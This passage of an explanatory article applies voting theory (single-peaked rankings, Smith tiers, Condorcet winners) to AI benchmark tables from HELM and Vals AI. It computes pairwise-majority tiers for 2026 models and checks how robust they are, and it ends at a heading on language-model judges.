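Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered with GPT-4-0613 in the middle. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other models by two metrics to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106.

In 1948, Duncan Black proved that an odd number of single-peaked rankings never produces a cycle. His proof starts with the voter whose favorite is in the middle when all the favorites are sorted along the line. That favorite beats any model to its left, because the middle voter and everyone whose favorite lies further right form a majority that prefers it. The same argument works for models to its right, so the middle voter's favorite is the Condorcet winner. The rankings are still single-peaked after that model is removed, so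 repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

Rankings can also be group-separable, meaning that any set of three or more models contains a smaller group that every ranking places either entirely above or entirely below the rest. For example, T and U might be large, accurate models and V and W small, fast ones. Two accuracy tasks rank them T, U, V, W and U, T, V, W, while a speed test ranks them W, V, T, U. All three rankings keep the large models together and the small models together. The majority order is T, U, V, W.

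Ken-Ichi Inada proved in the 1960s that an odd number of group-separable rankings can't produce a cycle either. In such rankings, any three models include one that every voter ranks either first or last of the three. That model beats both of the others if most voters put it first and loses to both if most put it last, so the three can't form a cycle. Longer cycles are also impossible, because without ties they would contain a cycle of three.

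Near-agreement is the most demanding of the structures. Gordienko and colleagues proved that pairwise majority produces a consistent order if no two rankings disagree about more than one pair of models. This condition allows disagreement about only one pair in the whole table, because two rankings that each differ from a third on a different pair disagree with each other about both pairs. For example, the orders A-B-C-D, B-A-C-D and A-B-C-D meet the condition, but replacing the last one with A-C-B-D would break it, since that order differs from B-A-C-D on two pairs. A limit of two pairs would not guarantee a consistent order, because any two of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B disagree about exactly two pairs, and together the three form a cycle.

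Rankings can avoid cycles without having any of these structures. Medium-sized tiers need both agreement and disagreement among tasks. For instance, if most tasks rank each of ten new models above each of twenty old ones but disagree about the order of the new models, the top tier can consist of those ten.

### How selective the rules are in simulations

Real voters' preferences fall somewhere between random and perfectly structured, so researchers have simulated cases in that range. Seedig (2015) drew rankings from several preference models in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*. In the spatial model, voters and alternatives are random points in a square, and voters prefer nearer alternatives. In the Mallows model, rankings closer to a shared reference ranking are more likely. With 51 voters and ten alternatives, a Condorcet winner existed in about half the trials with random rankings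 and in 96% of trials with the spatial model. With 50 alternatives, random rankings produced a Condorcet winner in only about a fifth of trials.

Seedig then compared how many alternatives different rules select on average. The Smith set was hardly more selective than a crude rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and every alternative otherwise. This is a serious weakness for a tiered leaderboard, because in these simulations the top tier usually held either one alternative or nearly all of them.

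The uncovered set and the bipartisan set did much better. With at least ten alternatives and voters who each had a consistent ranking, they discarded at least 75% of the alternatives on average under all the realistic settings, and even with random rankings. Brandt and colleagues note that when a coin flip decides each pair instead, the uncovered set almost always includes every alternative when the list is long, while the bipartisan set includes about half on average. Coin flips produce much more disorder than majority votes among 51 voters who each rank the whole list.

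Data from actual voters look even more orderly. Seedig examined 354 sets of pairwise majority results in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found a Condorcet winner in 345 of them. In the other nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, although one of the nine had 242 alternatives. None of these results establish how often AI benchmarks produce cycles, because rankings of models may vary more or less across tasks than rankings of candidates vary across voters.

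Brill and colleagues tested how much their margin of victory can shrink a large top tier. They kept only the members whose removal would require reversing the most results. Across six ways of generating results, with 5 to 30 alternatives, this left a single winner in about 73% of cases, including those that already had a Condorcet winner. In the rest, it usually left a large group. When the Smith set had more than ten members, about a third of them remained on average.

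Their method adds less information than it seems to. They proved that a member of the Smith set that beats more rivals never has a smaller margin of victory, and that members that beat the same number of rivals have equal margins. A leaderboard could therefore give at least as much detail by listing how many rivals each model beats. The method does use more than these counts when applied to the uncovered set. There it left about two alternatives when the results were close to coin flips and about 1.4 when voters had consistent rankings. Neither number grew with the length of the list.

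## Cycles and top tiers in published benchmark tables

How often AI benchmarks produce cycles depends mainly on what is counted as a voter. Cycles are common when the voters are accuracy, speed and answer length, each ranking the same models. When the voters are tasks scored only on answer quality, several published tables have a Condorcet winner, which is the only model in the top Smith tier.

### Metrics as voters on HELM

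Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating each metric as a voter. Four of their six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how closely an answer has to match the correct one. The other two measure efficiency, one by the time a model takes to answer and the other by the size of its answer in bytes.

They formed all 42 possible sets of three to six metrics and tested them on 83 sets of models. They chose 23 of the model sets by hand, for instance to compare models from one developer, and drew the other 60 at random. Each test combined one subject, one metric set and one model set, for a total of 198,702 tests. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

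In a separate search, however, the same researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. One was the cycle in formal logic among GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 only because it wins on length as well as accuracy, and the difference in length is less than one character. An MMLU answer needs only one letter, and few people choosing a model would care about an extra character. Without the length comparison, though, there would be no cycle.

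The figures of 51 subjects and 93.65% are compatible because they count different things. A subject counted among the 51 if the search found even one cycle among all the models with complete data. With accuracy, time and length as voters, 22 models had complete data, which gives 1,540 trios of models on each subject. If the three metrics ranked models at random, one trio in 18 would form a cycle, or about 86 per subject. The search also tried other sets of three metrics, including measures of the probability a model assigns to a text. With so many chances to find a cycle, it is more surprising that six subjects had none than that 51 had at least one.

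The 93.65% comes from much smaller groups. Of the 83 model sets, 78 contain only three to five models, which leaves few opportunities for a cycle. In the largest set, which has nine models, three metrics gave a consistent order in 80% of tests, compared with 14% for random rankings, and four metrics did so in 58%.

Some of the inconsistent orders contain no cycle of wins. With an even number of metrics, model A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C, which counts as a failure. Sixteen of the 42 metric sets contain an even number of metrics, so cycles explain only part of the 6.35% of tests that failed.

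The kind of metric matters even more than the number of models. For sets of three metrics, the results were:

| Voters | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics nearly duplicate one another. When two of them rank models in the same order, they form a majority against the efficiency metric, so the majority order is the order by accuracy. Of the 20 possible sets of three metrics, 16 contain at least two accuracy metrics, so much of the agreement on HELM comes from counting accuracy more than once.

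In the last row of the table, the voters measure different things, and the result is no better than chance. The 66.64% for random rankings covers all 42 metric sets, including those where ties are frequent. With exactly three voters and the same 83 model sets, random rankings would give a consistent order in 80% to 83% of tests, and the observed figure is 80.84%.

Gordienko and colleagues also checked for two structures that rule out cycles. Across all tests, 69% were single-peaked and 77% were group-separable, compared with 35% and 37% for random rankings. Both structures became rarer when the tests had more models or included an efficiency metric. With nine models and three metrics, only 23% of tests were single-peaked.

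With accuracy, time and length as voters, 3,081 of 4,731 tests had at least one of the structures, but 3,825 had a consistent order. The structures therefore help explain why cycles are absent, but checking the pairwise results directly is a better way to detect cycles.

Small changes in response time could also alter many of these orders. The researchers let each model's response time vary by up to 10% in either direction. Some combination of these changes would alter the order in 33% of the 3,825 consistent cases and change the winner in 14%. Response times depend partly on a provider's servers, so they could easily differ by this much without any change in the models.

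### Condorcet winners and the Smith set as a shortlist

Someone choosing a single model doesn't need a full ranking if there is a Condorcet winner. Gordienko and colleagues counted how often one exists on HELM and on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for older kinds of machine learning that include no language models. The PMLB results cover six classifiers, such as decision trees and random forests, on 63 datasets, and the OpenML results cover seven classifiers on 80 datasets.

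| Benchmark | Voters | Consistent order | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, time, answer length | 3,825 of 4,731 (81%) | 3,965 of 4,731 (84%) | 89% |
| PMLB | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 51 of 63 (81%) | 60 of 63 (95%) | 80% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, prediction time | 40 of 80 (50%) | 61 of 80 (76%) | 76% |

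The counts come from the paper, and the last column is calculated for three random rankings of the same numbers of models. Three rankings of a handful of models usually produce a winner even by chance, so high counts are to be expected. Only PMLB, where all three metrics measure some form of accuracy, clearly exceeds the random figure. OpenML matches it, and on HELM a winner is rarer than chance would suggest.

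When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the Smith set as a shortlist, along with the conflicting results among its models. Users then choose from the shortlist according to their purpose, for example taking the most accurate model if accuracy matters most.

On OpenML, 19 of the 80 datasets had no Condorcet winner. In 18 of those 19, the Smith set was smaller than the full list of seven classifiers. Without ties, a Smith set cannot have exactly two members, so each of these 18 sets contains three to six classifiers. Counting the 61 datasets with a winner, the Smith set excluded at least one classifier on 79 of the 80, though this is a modest test because a set of six would also pass.

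Choosing the most accurate member of the Smith set also avoids the set's main flaw, that it can contain dominated models. If a model in the set loses to a rival on every metric, the rival must also be in the set and is more accurate, so the dominated model is never chosen. This only helps when picking one model. A tiered leaderboard would still put both models in the same tier, and the recommended procedure does not divide the models below the top group into tiers.

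The researchers also propose a way to combine the orders from separate subjects into one order for the whole benchmark. The result is the order that best preserves the rankings shared by large groups of subjects. Unlike Smith tiers, this method requires a consistent order on every subject, and only 78% of the researchers' combinations of models and metrics met that requirement on all 57 subjects.

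Average rank avoids cycles, but adding a model reversed the order of other models on 44 of the 57 subjects. This count is as generous as the count of cycles, because it includes a subject if even one of the 105 pairs among its 15 most accurate models was reversed.

### Tasks as voters

Most leaderboards compare models only on the quality of their answers, so the natural voters are tasks or subjects. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* used the same HELM results to compare 22 models on accuracy, with the 57 MMLU subjects as voters. One model beat every other, so the top tier contains only that model, even though the same data contained cycles in 51 subjects when metrics were the voters.

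The paper also found a Condorcet winner in a much larger table, which covers 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a list of downloadable models that Hugging Face maintained until 2025. If the rankings were random, a single winner among thousands of models would be very unlikely, so the result is good evidence that the task rankings agree on which model is best.

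It is not evidence that they agree on the rest, because the other 4,506 models could form a long ranking or one very large second tier. Many are close variants of one another, uploaded by just 718 accounts, and large tiers tend to form in long lists of nearly equal competitors.

In some tables, the top tier is clear without any calculation. On Stanford CRFM's Arabic leaderboard, Arabic.AI LLM-X had the highest score on six of seven benchmarks, so it beats every rival by pairwise majority. CRFM later found a bug that affected two of the benchmarks. Even without those two, the model came first on five of the seven, so it remains the Condorcet winner. Arabic.AI, the company behind the model, helped produce the leaderboard, and neither tiers nor averages can correct for that.

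A fuller example is the HELM Long Context leaderboard, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025. It tests eleven models on five tasks with very long inputs. Two involve answering questions from a large pile of passages, two involve answering questions about a novel or summarizing it, and one involves finding a particular passage in a long conversation. Counting each task as one vote gives these Smith tiers:

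| Tier | Models, with mean score |
|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 (0.588) |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 mini (0.530), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.527), Palmyra X5 (0.525), Llama 4 Maverick (0.519) |
| 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (0.497) |
| 4 | Amazon Nova Premier (0.500) |
| 5 | Llama 4 Scout (0.469) |
| 6 | Amazon Nova Lite (0.404) |
| 7 | GPT-4.1 nano (0.395) |
| 8 | Amazon Nova Pro (0.392) |

The second tier comes from a loop that includes a tie. GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5 by three tasks to two, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beats GPT-4.1 mini by the same margin. Palmyra X5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tie, with two wins each and equal scores on the fifth task. Because the wins alone don't form a cycle, the Schwartz set, which ignores ties, would split the tier, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick first, then GPT-4.1 mini, then Palmyra X5.

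Ranking the models by mean score contradicts only three of the 55 pairwise results, each decided by three tasks to two. It puts GPT-4.1 mini above Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which both beat it, and Nova Premier above Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which also beat it. The mean scores within each pair differ by at most 0.011.

A shared place seems more justified than a strict order for the four models in the second tier. Their means lie within 0.011 of one another, while GPT-4.1 is 0.058 ahead of the best of them. But at the bottom of the table, GPT-4.1 nano and Nova Pro get separate tiers although their means differ by only 0.003 and nano won three tasks to two. Each task used only 100 test items, so that boundary could easily be the result of chance in sampling.

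*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* covers newer models but uses a much narrower test. The models read a Japanese company's reply to an investor and rate the company's commitment on a scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The 45 scoring variants combine five sets of instructions, three settings for the randomness of answers and three metrics, and they produced no cycle. From best to worst, the order was Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Claude won 67% to 82% of its comparisons with each rival, and Gemini won 60% of its comparisons with Qwen.

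The Smith tiers would therefore hold one model each, which would overstate what the study established. All 45 variants use the same 253 items, so they are far from independent. With the standard instructions, accuracy ranged from 54.2% for Qwen to 61.7% for Claude, while always giving the most common label would have scored 54.9%. None of the six differences in accuracy remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

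The lack of cycles isn't surprising, because even if the 45 variants had ranked the four models at random, there would have been a Condorcet winner more than 80% of the time. The researchers say their result doesn't contradict reports of cycles elsewhere, since cycles are more likely with larger and more varied sets of models and tasks.

Changing which metrics counted as voters affected the aggregate score in one case. When the researchers restored two metrics they had left out for separating the models poorly, one of which depended on just two test items, Qwen moved above Gemini under the Bradley–Terry model but not under the Borda count. It is worth checking whether some voters are mostly noise before treating a disagreement between ranking rules as a finding about the models.

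### Do benchmark results follow one dimension?

A table should have few cycles if most of its benchmarks measure roughly the same ability. In the extreme case, each model has one level of ability and a higher level always means a better score. Every task would then rank the models identically, apart from sampling error, and every Smith tier would hold one model.

Stanford CRFM tested a version of this idea in June 2025 with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each AI model *i* one ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *q* one difficulty *d_q*:

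$$P(i \text{ answers } q \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-d_q)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a question in place of another model. CRFM applied the formula to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested it on answers it hadn't used for fitting. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the formula assigned the higher chance of success to the correct one 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

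This is weaker support for a single dimension than it looks. Some questions are too hard for nearly every model, so a formula that used only question difficulty would also do well. The 83% is also an average over datasets, and one ability may describe a model's results within each dataset even if the models rank differently across datasets. When datasets are the voters, only those differences across datasets can produce cycles.

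CRFM found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its Long Context leaderboard and HELM Capabilities, which covers general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. Long-context tasks are quite different from these, so much of what makes a model good at one set must help with the other. Among eleven models, though, a correlation of 0.90 still means that a typical model's rank differs by about 1.4 places between the two leaderboards.

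Gordienko and colleagues cite Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) and Moritz Hardt (2025) for the view that benchmark results often vary along only a few dimensions, and sometimes along nearly one. By contrast, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites a 2026 study by Harshita Diddee and colleagues, which found that benchmarks meant to measure the same capability can rank models differently.

These findings fit together if one general ability separates strong models from weak ones, and more specific strengths decide the order among models of similar ability. Cycles should then appear mostly among similar models, as they do on the Long Context leaderboard, where the only shared tier contains four models with nearly equal means. This explanation also suggests that a single score summarizes a wide range of models reasonably well but is poor at separating the leaders, which is often what readers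 most want a leaderboard to do.

Even if models differed along a single dimension of ability, cycles could still form when the comparison includes cost or speed. More capable models are often slower, so efficiency metrics often rank models in a different order than accuracy tests do. High agreement between accuracy tests is therefore consistent with frequent cycles on HELM's mixed metrics.

### Why HELM changed its aggregate score

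HELM's organizers switched from the mean win rate to the mean score for HELM Capabilities, which launched in March 2025 with 22 models and five tests. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, they switched because a model's mean win rate depends on the other models in the table and is sensitive to small changes in score.

The Long Context results illustrate the second reason. On the task of finding a passage in a conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, just behind Llama 4 Maverick at 0.215 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.216. If GPT-4.1 had scored 0.217, it would have passed both, raising its mean win rate by four percentage points but its mean score by only 0.0006.

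Pairwise majority avoids the first problem, at least for the result between any two models, but shares the second. It counts a task as a full win however small the margin, so Llama 4 Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini only because it scored 0.161 on summarization against 0.160. Smith tiers are slightly less sensitive to such margins, because reversing a close result often leaves the tiers unchanged. Here, the two models would still share a tier if GPT-4.1 mini had won.

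The switch to mean scores also brings back the problem of mixed units, which had led HELM's organizers to choose the mean win rate. On the Long Context leaderboard, Stanford CRFM averages different kinds of scores, including the share of exact matches and a measure of overlap with a reference summary. Summarization scores range only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on the harder of the two multi-passage tasks range from 0.35 to 0.70. The gap between the best and worst models on summarization therefore affects the mean less than a fifth as much as the gap on the multi-passage task. Llama 4 Scout scores highest on summarizing novels, but this barely raises its average.

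The new rule is steadier and doesn't depend on which other models are included, but it gives more weight to tasks whose scores are more spread out. Anyone who considers that weighting arbitrary has a good reason to publish pairwise results alongside the mean.

### How old the tables are

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The HELM results on MMLU cover models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2. The BIG-Bench Hard table ends in 2025, when its leaderboard closed. The Long Context table includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, and the Arabic leaderboard goes up to GPT-5.1. Only the financial study includes models from 2026, and it covers four models on one task.

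HELM may not fill this gap soon. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, new versions have no fixed schedule, and the maintainers no longer have time to support research collaborations. The age of the tables matters because cycles are more likely when models are closely matched. A list that mixes GPT-4 with much weaker models is easier to rank than one that contains only leading models released around the same time.

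## A calculation on the leading models of 2026

Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, release notes from a company that tests AI models, contains late-2026 scores on seven tests of finance, law and coding. Under pairwise majority, the scores form no cycle, and every Smith tier holds one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first because it beats each of the others. However, its win over Google's Gemini 4 Neon depends on a lead of 0.07 percentage points on one test, and Neon has the higher mean score and mean win rate.

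The scores and the Vals Index are the company's own. The win counts, tiers and averages below are new calculations from those scores.

### Where the scores come from

The tables AI companies publish when they launch a model are poorly suited to this kind of count. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes Anthropic's table for its latest models. Several rows have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, and on one cybersecurity test the companies used different tasks.

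Vals AI runs the tests itself and combines seven of them into its Vals Index:

- Finance Agent: the core tasks of a financial analyst
- Earnings Modeling Bench: financial modeling
- Tax Agent Bench: tax work
- Legal Research Bench: legal research
- Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark: legal work with documents, spreadsheets and presentations
- Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks in a computer's command line
- Vibe Code Bench: building web applications

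The calculation treats all seven tests in the index as voters and includes every model for which the release notes list all seven scores. Both rules were set before any counting. Six models qualify: Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Model | Finance | Earnings | Tax | Legal research | Harvey legal | Terminal | Vibe Code |
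|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56 | 76.46 | 54.89 | 56.25 | 19.58 | 61.62 | 93.70 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 67.16 | 76.47 | 51.78 | 55.77 | 17.50 | 63.13 | 89.06 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 66.68 | 70.83 | 40.35 | 41.35 | 21.25 | 48.49 | 86.66 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.49 | 70.00 | 24.87 | 37.50 | 11.67 | 63.64 | 84.89 |
| Hy4 | 64.70 | 66.18 | 34.40 | 41.35 | 12.50 | 39.39 | 81.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.96 | 73.33 | 15.17 | 25.96 | 1.67 | 49.49 | 84.00 |

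The notes are undated, but Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* shows the same finance scores for the first five models on November 19, 2026. Carbon's tax score first appeared as 48.86 and later as 51.78. The table uses the later figure, but using the earlier one would not change any pairwise result.

The models took the same tests at different effort settings. Carbon ran at "high", Qwen at "xhigh", and Kimi and Terra at "max". More effort doesn't always improve the score. According to Franzen, Fable did worse on FrontierCode at its maximum setting than at the one below, and an average task cost $44.70 at maximum, compared with $6.72 at "high". The results therefore apply to the models as the tester configured them.

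### Six models, six tiers

Each cell below gives the number of tests, out of seven, on which the model in the row outscores the model in the column.

| | Neon | Carbon | Qwen | Hy4 | Kimi | Terra | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Carbon | 2 | – | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 | – | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Hy4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 6 | 1 |
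| Terra | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 0 |

Qwen and Hy4 tie on legal research, so the two entries comparing them add up to six. Every arrow in the majority graph points down the list, from Neon to the five models below it, from Carbon to the four below it, and so on. The graph therefore has no cycle, and Neon is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other model.

If the seven tests had ranked the six models at random, there would still have been a Condorcet winner about 70% of the time, so finding one is only weak evidence that the tests agree. The size of the wins is better evidence. In 11 of the 15 pairs, the loser ranked higher on at most one test, whereas random rankings would produce about two such pairs.

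The next table compares the tiers with three aggregate scores. One is the Vals Index itself.

| Model | Smith tier | Mean score | Mean win rate | Vals Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 61.6 | 89% | 70.87 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2 | 60.1 | 80% | 70.45 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 3 | 53.7 | 56% | 63.20 |
| Hy4 | 4 | 48.5 | 24% | 59.35 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | 50.6 | 34% | 62.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 6 | 43.7 | 17% | 60.17 |

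All four methods give the same first three places. Hy4 is fourth by pairwise majority, fifth by both averages and last on the Vals Index. The order from the averages conflicts with one pairwise result, Hy4's win over Kimi. The index order conflicts with that result and with Hy4's win over Terra.

Hy4 beats Kimi on four tests (finance, tax and both legal tests), and Kimi beats Hy4 on three (earnings modeling and both coding tests). Hy4 wins Harvey's benchmark by only 0.83 points and Kimi wins Terminal-Bench by 24, but each counts as one win. If Kimi had scored one point higher on Harvey's benchmark, the tiers would have matched the ranking by mean score exactly.

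It is hard to say which order is right without knowing what the reader wants. Five of the seven tests concern finance or law, which favors Hy4. Giving finance, law and coding one vote each doesn't remove that advantage, since Hy4 beats both Kimi and Terra on most of the finance and law tests. For coding, Kimi is the better choice regardless of the tier order. Readers can see from the tier order that Hy4 wins more kinds of task than its index score suggests, but not how badly it does on one of them.

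The closest these models come to a cycle is also at the bottom of the list. Hy4 beats Kimi and Kimi beats Terra, so the cycle would be complete if Terra beat Hy4. Terra would have to gain at least 8.8 points on Finance Agent to beat Hy4, and more on any other test it lost to it.

Every model's index score is well above the plain mean of its seven column scores, so the index isn't that mean. Partial credit may be one reason for the gap. In a separate index for law, Vals AI uses the share of criteria met on Harvey's benchmark, and the best model reaches 96.3% on that measure. In the table above, scores for the same benchmark run from 1.67% to 21.25%. Two averages of the same tests can differ considerably, and readers who see only the final number can't tell why.

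### Adding Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Vals Index with 71.31% on November 16, 2026, according to Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks*. The release notes give its scores on all seven tests except legal research. The missing score doesn't affect who wins, because Fable is ahead of each of the six models on at least four of the other tests. Fable therefore forms a new top tier by itself, and the other tiers don't change.

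Its win over Neon is much less secure than this suggests.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Neon | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 69.47 | 68.56 | +0.91 |
| Earnings Modeling Bench | 77.38 | 76.46 | +0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.15 | 61.62 | +3.53 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 93.77 | 93.70 | +0.07 |
| Harvey's benchmark | 5.00 | 19.58 | −14.58 |
| Tax Agent Bench | 32.09 | 54.89 | −22.80 |

Fable leads Neon on four of the six tests by a total of 5.4 points, and Neon leads on the other two by a total of 37.4. If Neon had scored 0.08 points more on Vibe Code Bench, each model would have led on three tests, and the result would have depended on legal research. Neon would probably have won that test, because its 56.25% is higher than the score that had put Carbon first of 87 models, and Fable was not first when the company tested it. Neon would then have been the Condorcet winner, with Fable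 second.

The company has since changed how it grades Vibe Code Bench, so that a test passes only if every step succeeds. This lowered scores and changed the order in the middle of the leaderboard. The table above uses the earlier grading for every model, so a lead of 0.07 points may not hold under the new grading.

Fable is very unlikely to rank higher than third by plain mean. It would need 88% on legal research to match Neon's mean and 78% to match Carbon's, but no score on that test in the notes is above 56.25%. On the six tests for which Fable's scores are known, its mean win rate among the seven models is also slightly lower than Neon's, at 75% against 78%. Pairwise majority and the Vals Index put Fable first, while the two simple averages put Neon first.

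A tier list with Fable alone at the top would badly mislead a user who needs help with tax returns. The mean would mislead a programmer less, since Neon is only 3.5 points behind on Terminal-Bench and practically level on Vibe Code Bench. On these scores, the mean is the better guide for someone who doesn't know which of the seven kinds of work they will need. The tiers are useful for showing that Fable is ahead more often than not, though usually by very little.

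Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen can also join the list, because its one missing score, on Harvey's benchmark, can't change any of its pairwise results. It loses to Fable and the other two Gemini models and beats the remaining four, so adding it creates a tier between Carbon and Qwen, for a total of eight models in eight tiers.

The list still omits some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have index scores of 70.85% and 70.18%, within about a point of Fable, Neon and Carbon. A table with all five would be a harder test than this one.

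### Three checks

Dropping one test at a time leaves six, so two models can tie at three tests each. Neon, Carbon and Qwen keep the first three places among the original six models whichever test is dropped. If Finance Agent, Tax Agent Bench, Legal Research Bench or Harvey's benchmark is dropped, Hy4 ties with both Kimi and Terra, and all three fall into one tier. Dropping any of the other three tests leaves the tiers unchanged.

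The averages also depend on which tests are included. Kimi has the highest Terminal-Bench score of the six models and Hy4 has the lowest. Without that test, Hy4 ranks above Kimi on both mean score and mean win rate, as it does by pairwise majority.

Fable's place alone at the top also depends on all four tests it won against Neon. If Fable trails both Neon and Carbon on legal research, dropping any one of those four tests would leave it tied with both, and at least these three models would share the top tier.

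The next check ignores small differences between scores. Vals AI prints a ± figure beside most of its scores. Its *Claude Fable 5* shows figures from 0.28 to 4.61 points for an older Anthropic model, with a median of about 2. These are only a rough guide to the errors in the newer models' scores, and the error in a difference between two scores is usually larger than the error in either score.

If only differences above 2 points count, Hy4 and Kimi win three tests each and share a tier. The winners of the other matchups among the six models don't change. At a threshold of 4.61 points, Hy4 and Kimi are still tied, with one test each. Neon still beats Carbon, but only because of its 4.64-point lead on Vibe Code Bench, so a slightly higher threshold would tie them.

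Fable loses first place at both thresholds. With a threshold of 2 points, its only remaining win over Neon is on Terminal-Bench, while Neon keeps its wins on tax and Harvey's benchmark. With the higher threshold, Fable has no wins over Neon and also loses to Carbon by two tests to one. No cycle appears at either threshold.

The strongest reason to doubt the top of the tier list is that Fable has the first tier to itself because of three differences of less than one point. A reader would reasonably take a separate first tier as a sign of a clear lead, so a tier shared with Neon would be less misleading.

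The last check is to remove one model at a time. Since the results contain no cycle, the remaining models keep their order in the Smith ranking, each in its own tier. The ranking by mean win rate is less stable. With all six models, Hy4 has a mean win rate of 24% and Terra 17%. Without Kimi, Hy4 drops to 16% and Terra rises to 18%, so they swap places even though their test scores are the same. Much of Hy4's lead came from beating Kimi on four tests, while Terra beat Kimi on only one.

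### Other indexes and other voters

The calculation leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, because the release notes give too few of its scores. Its rank varies widely across published indexes. It ranked seventh of 40 on the Vals Index, with 67.66%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second, behind Fable and ahead of Carbon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable (16.4%), Carbon (10.9%) and Neon (10.1%).

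The choice of tests explains much of this. Science makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GDPx includes biology, chip design and materials science among its eleven fields. The seven tests in the Vals Index include no science. Astra leads the same company's separate science index, but came 27th on Finance Agent. Refusals triggered by safety filters also lower the GDPx scores of Astra and Fable, according to Kan and colleagues, who publish a second ranking without the three fields where the filters sometimes intervene.

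If each of the three indexes counts as one vote, Fable beats Astra two to one, Astra beats Carbon two to one, and Fable beats Carbon three to zero. These results don't form a cycle either, but with so few models a cycle would be unlikely even if the rankings were random.

An index can also hide a split within its own results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Smith tiers would hide such a split too, because they also report only the overall winner of each pair.

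Current models do form a cycle once cost and speed become voters. The Vals AI leaderboard for Finance Agent lists all three measures.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
| Qwen 4 Max | 66.68% | $1.74 | 24 min 25 s |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 65.12% | $4.36 | 17 min 58 s |

Neon beats Qwen on accuracy and time, Qwen beats Hydrogen on accuracy and cost, and Hydrogen beats Neon on cost and time. This cycle is a trade-off, like the one Gordienko and colleagues found on HELM. On quality alone, Neon beats Hydrogen on all six tests for which both have scores. A buyer with a fixed budget or deadline would learn more from the separate accuracy, cost and time columns than from a tier containing all three models.

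## Experiments with language models as judges

Many open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, have no answer key, so leaderboards often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. These judgments are regularly inconsistent on single prompts. In one early experiment, though, the inconsistencies canceled out across about 800 prompts, and the 20 models formed a ranking without cycles. Some researchers treat cycles in a judge's preferences as errors to remove, while others think they arise because a judge mixes several orderings that are each consistent.

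### Where cycles can arise

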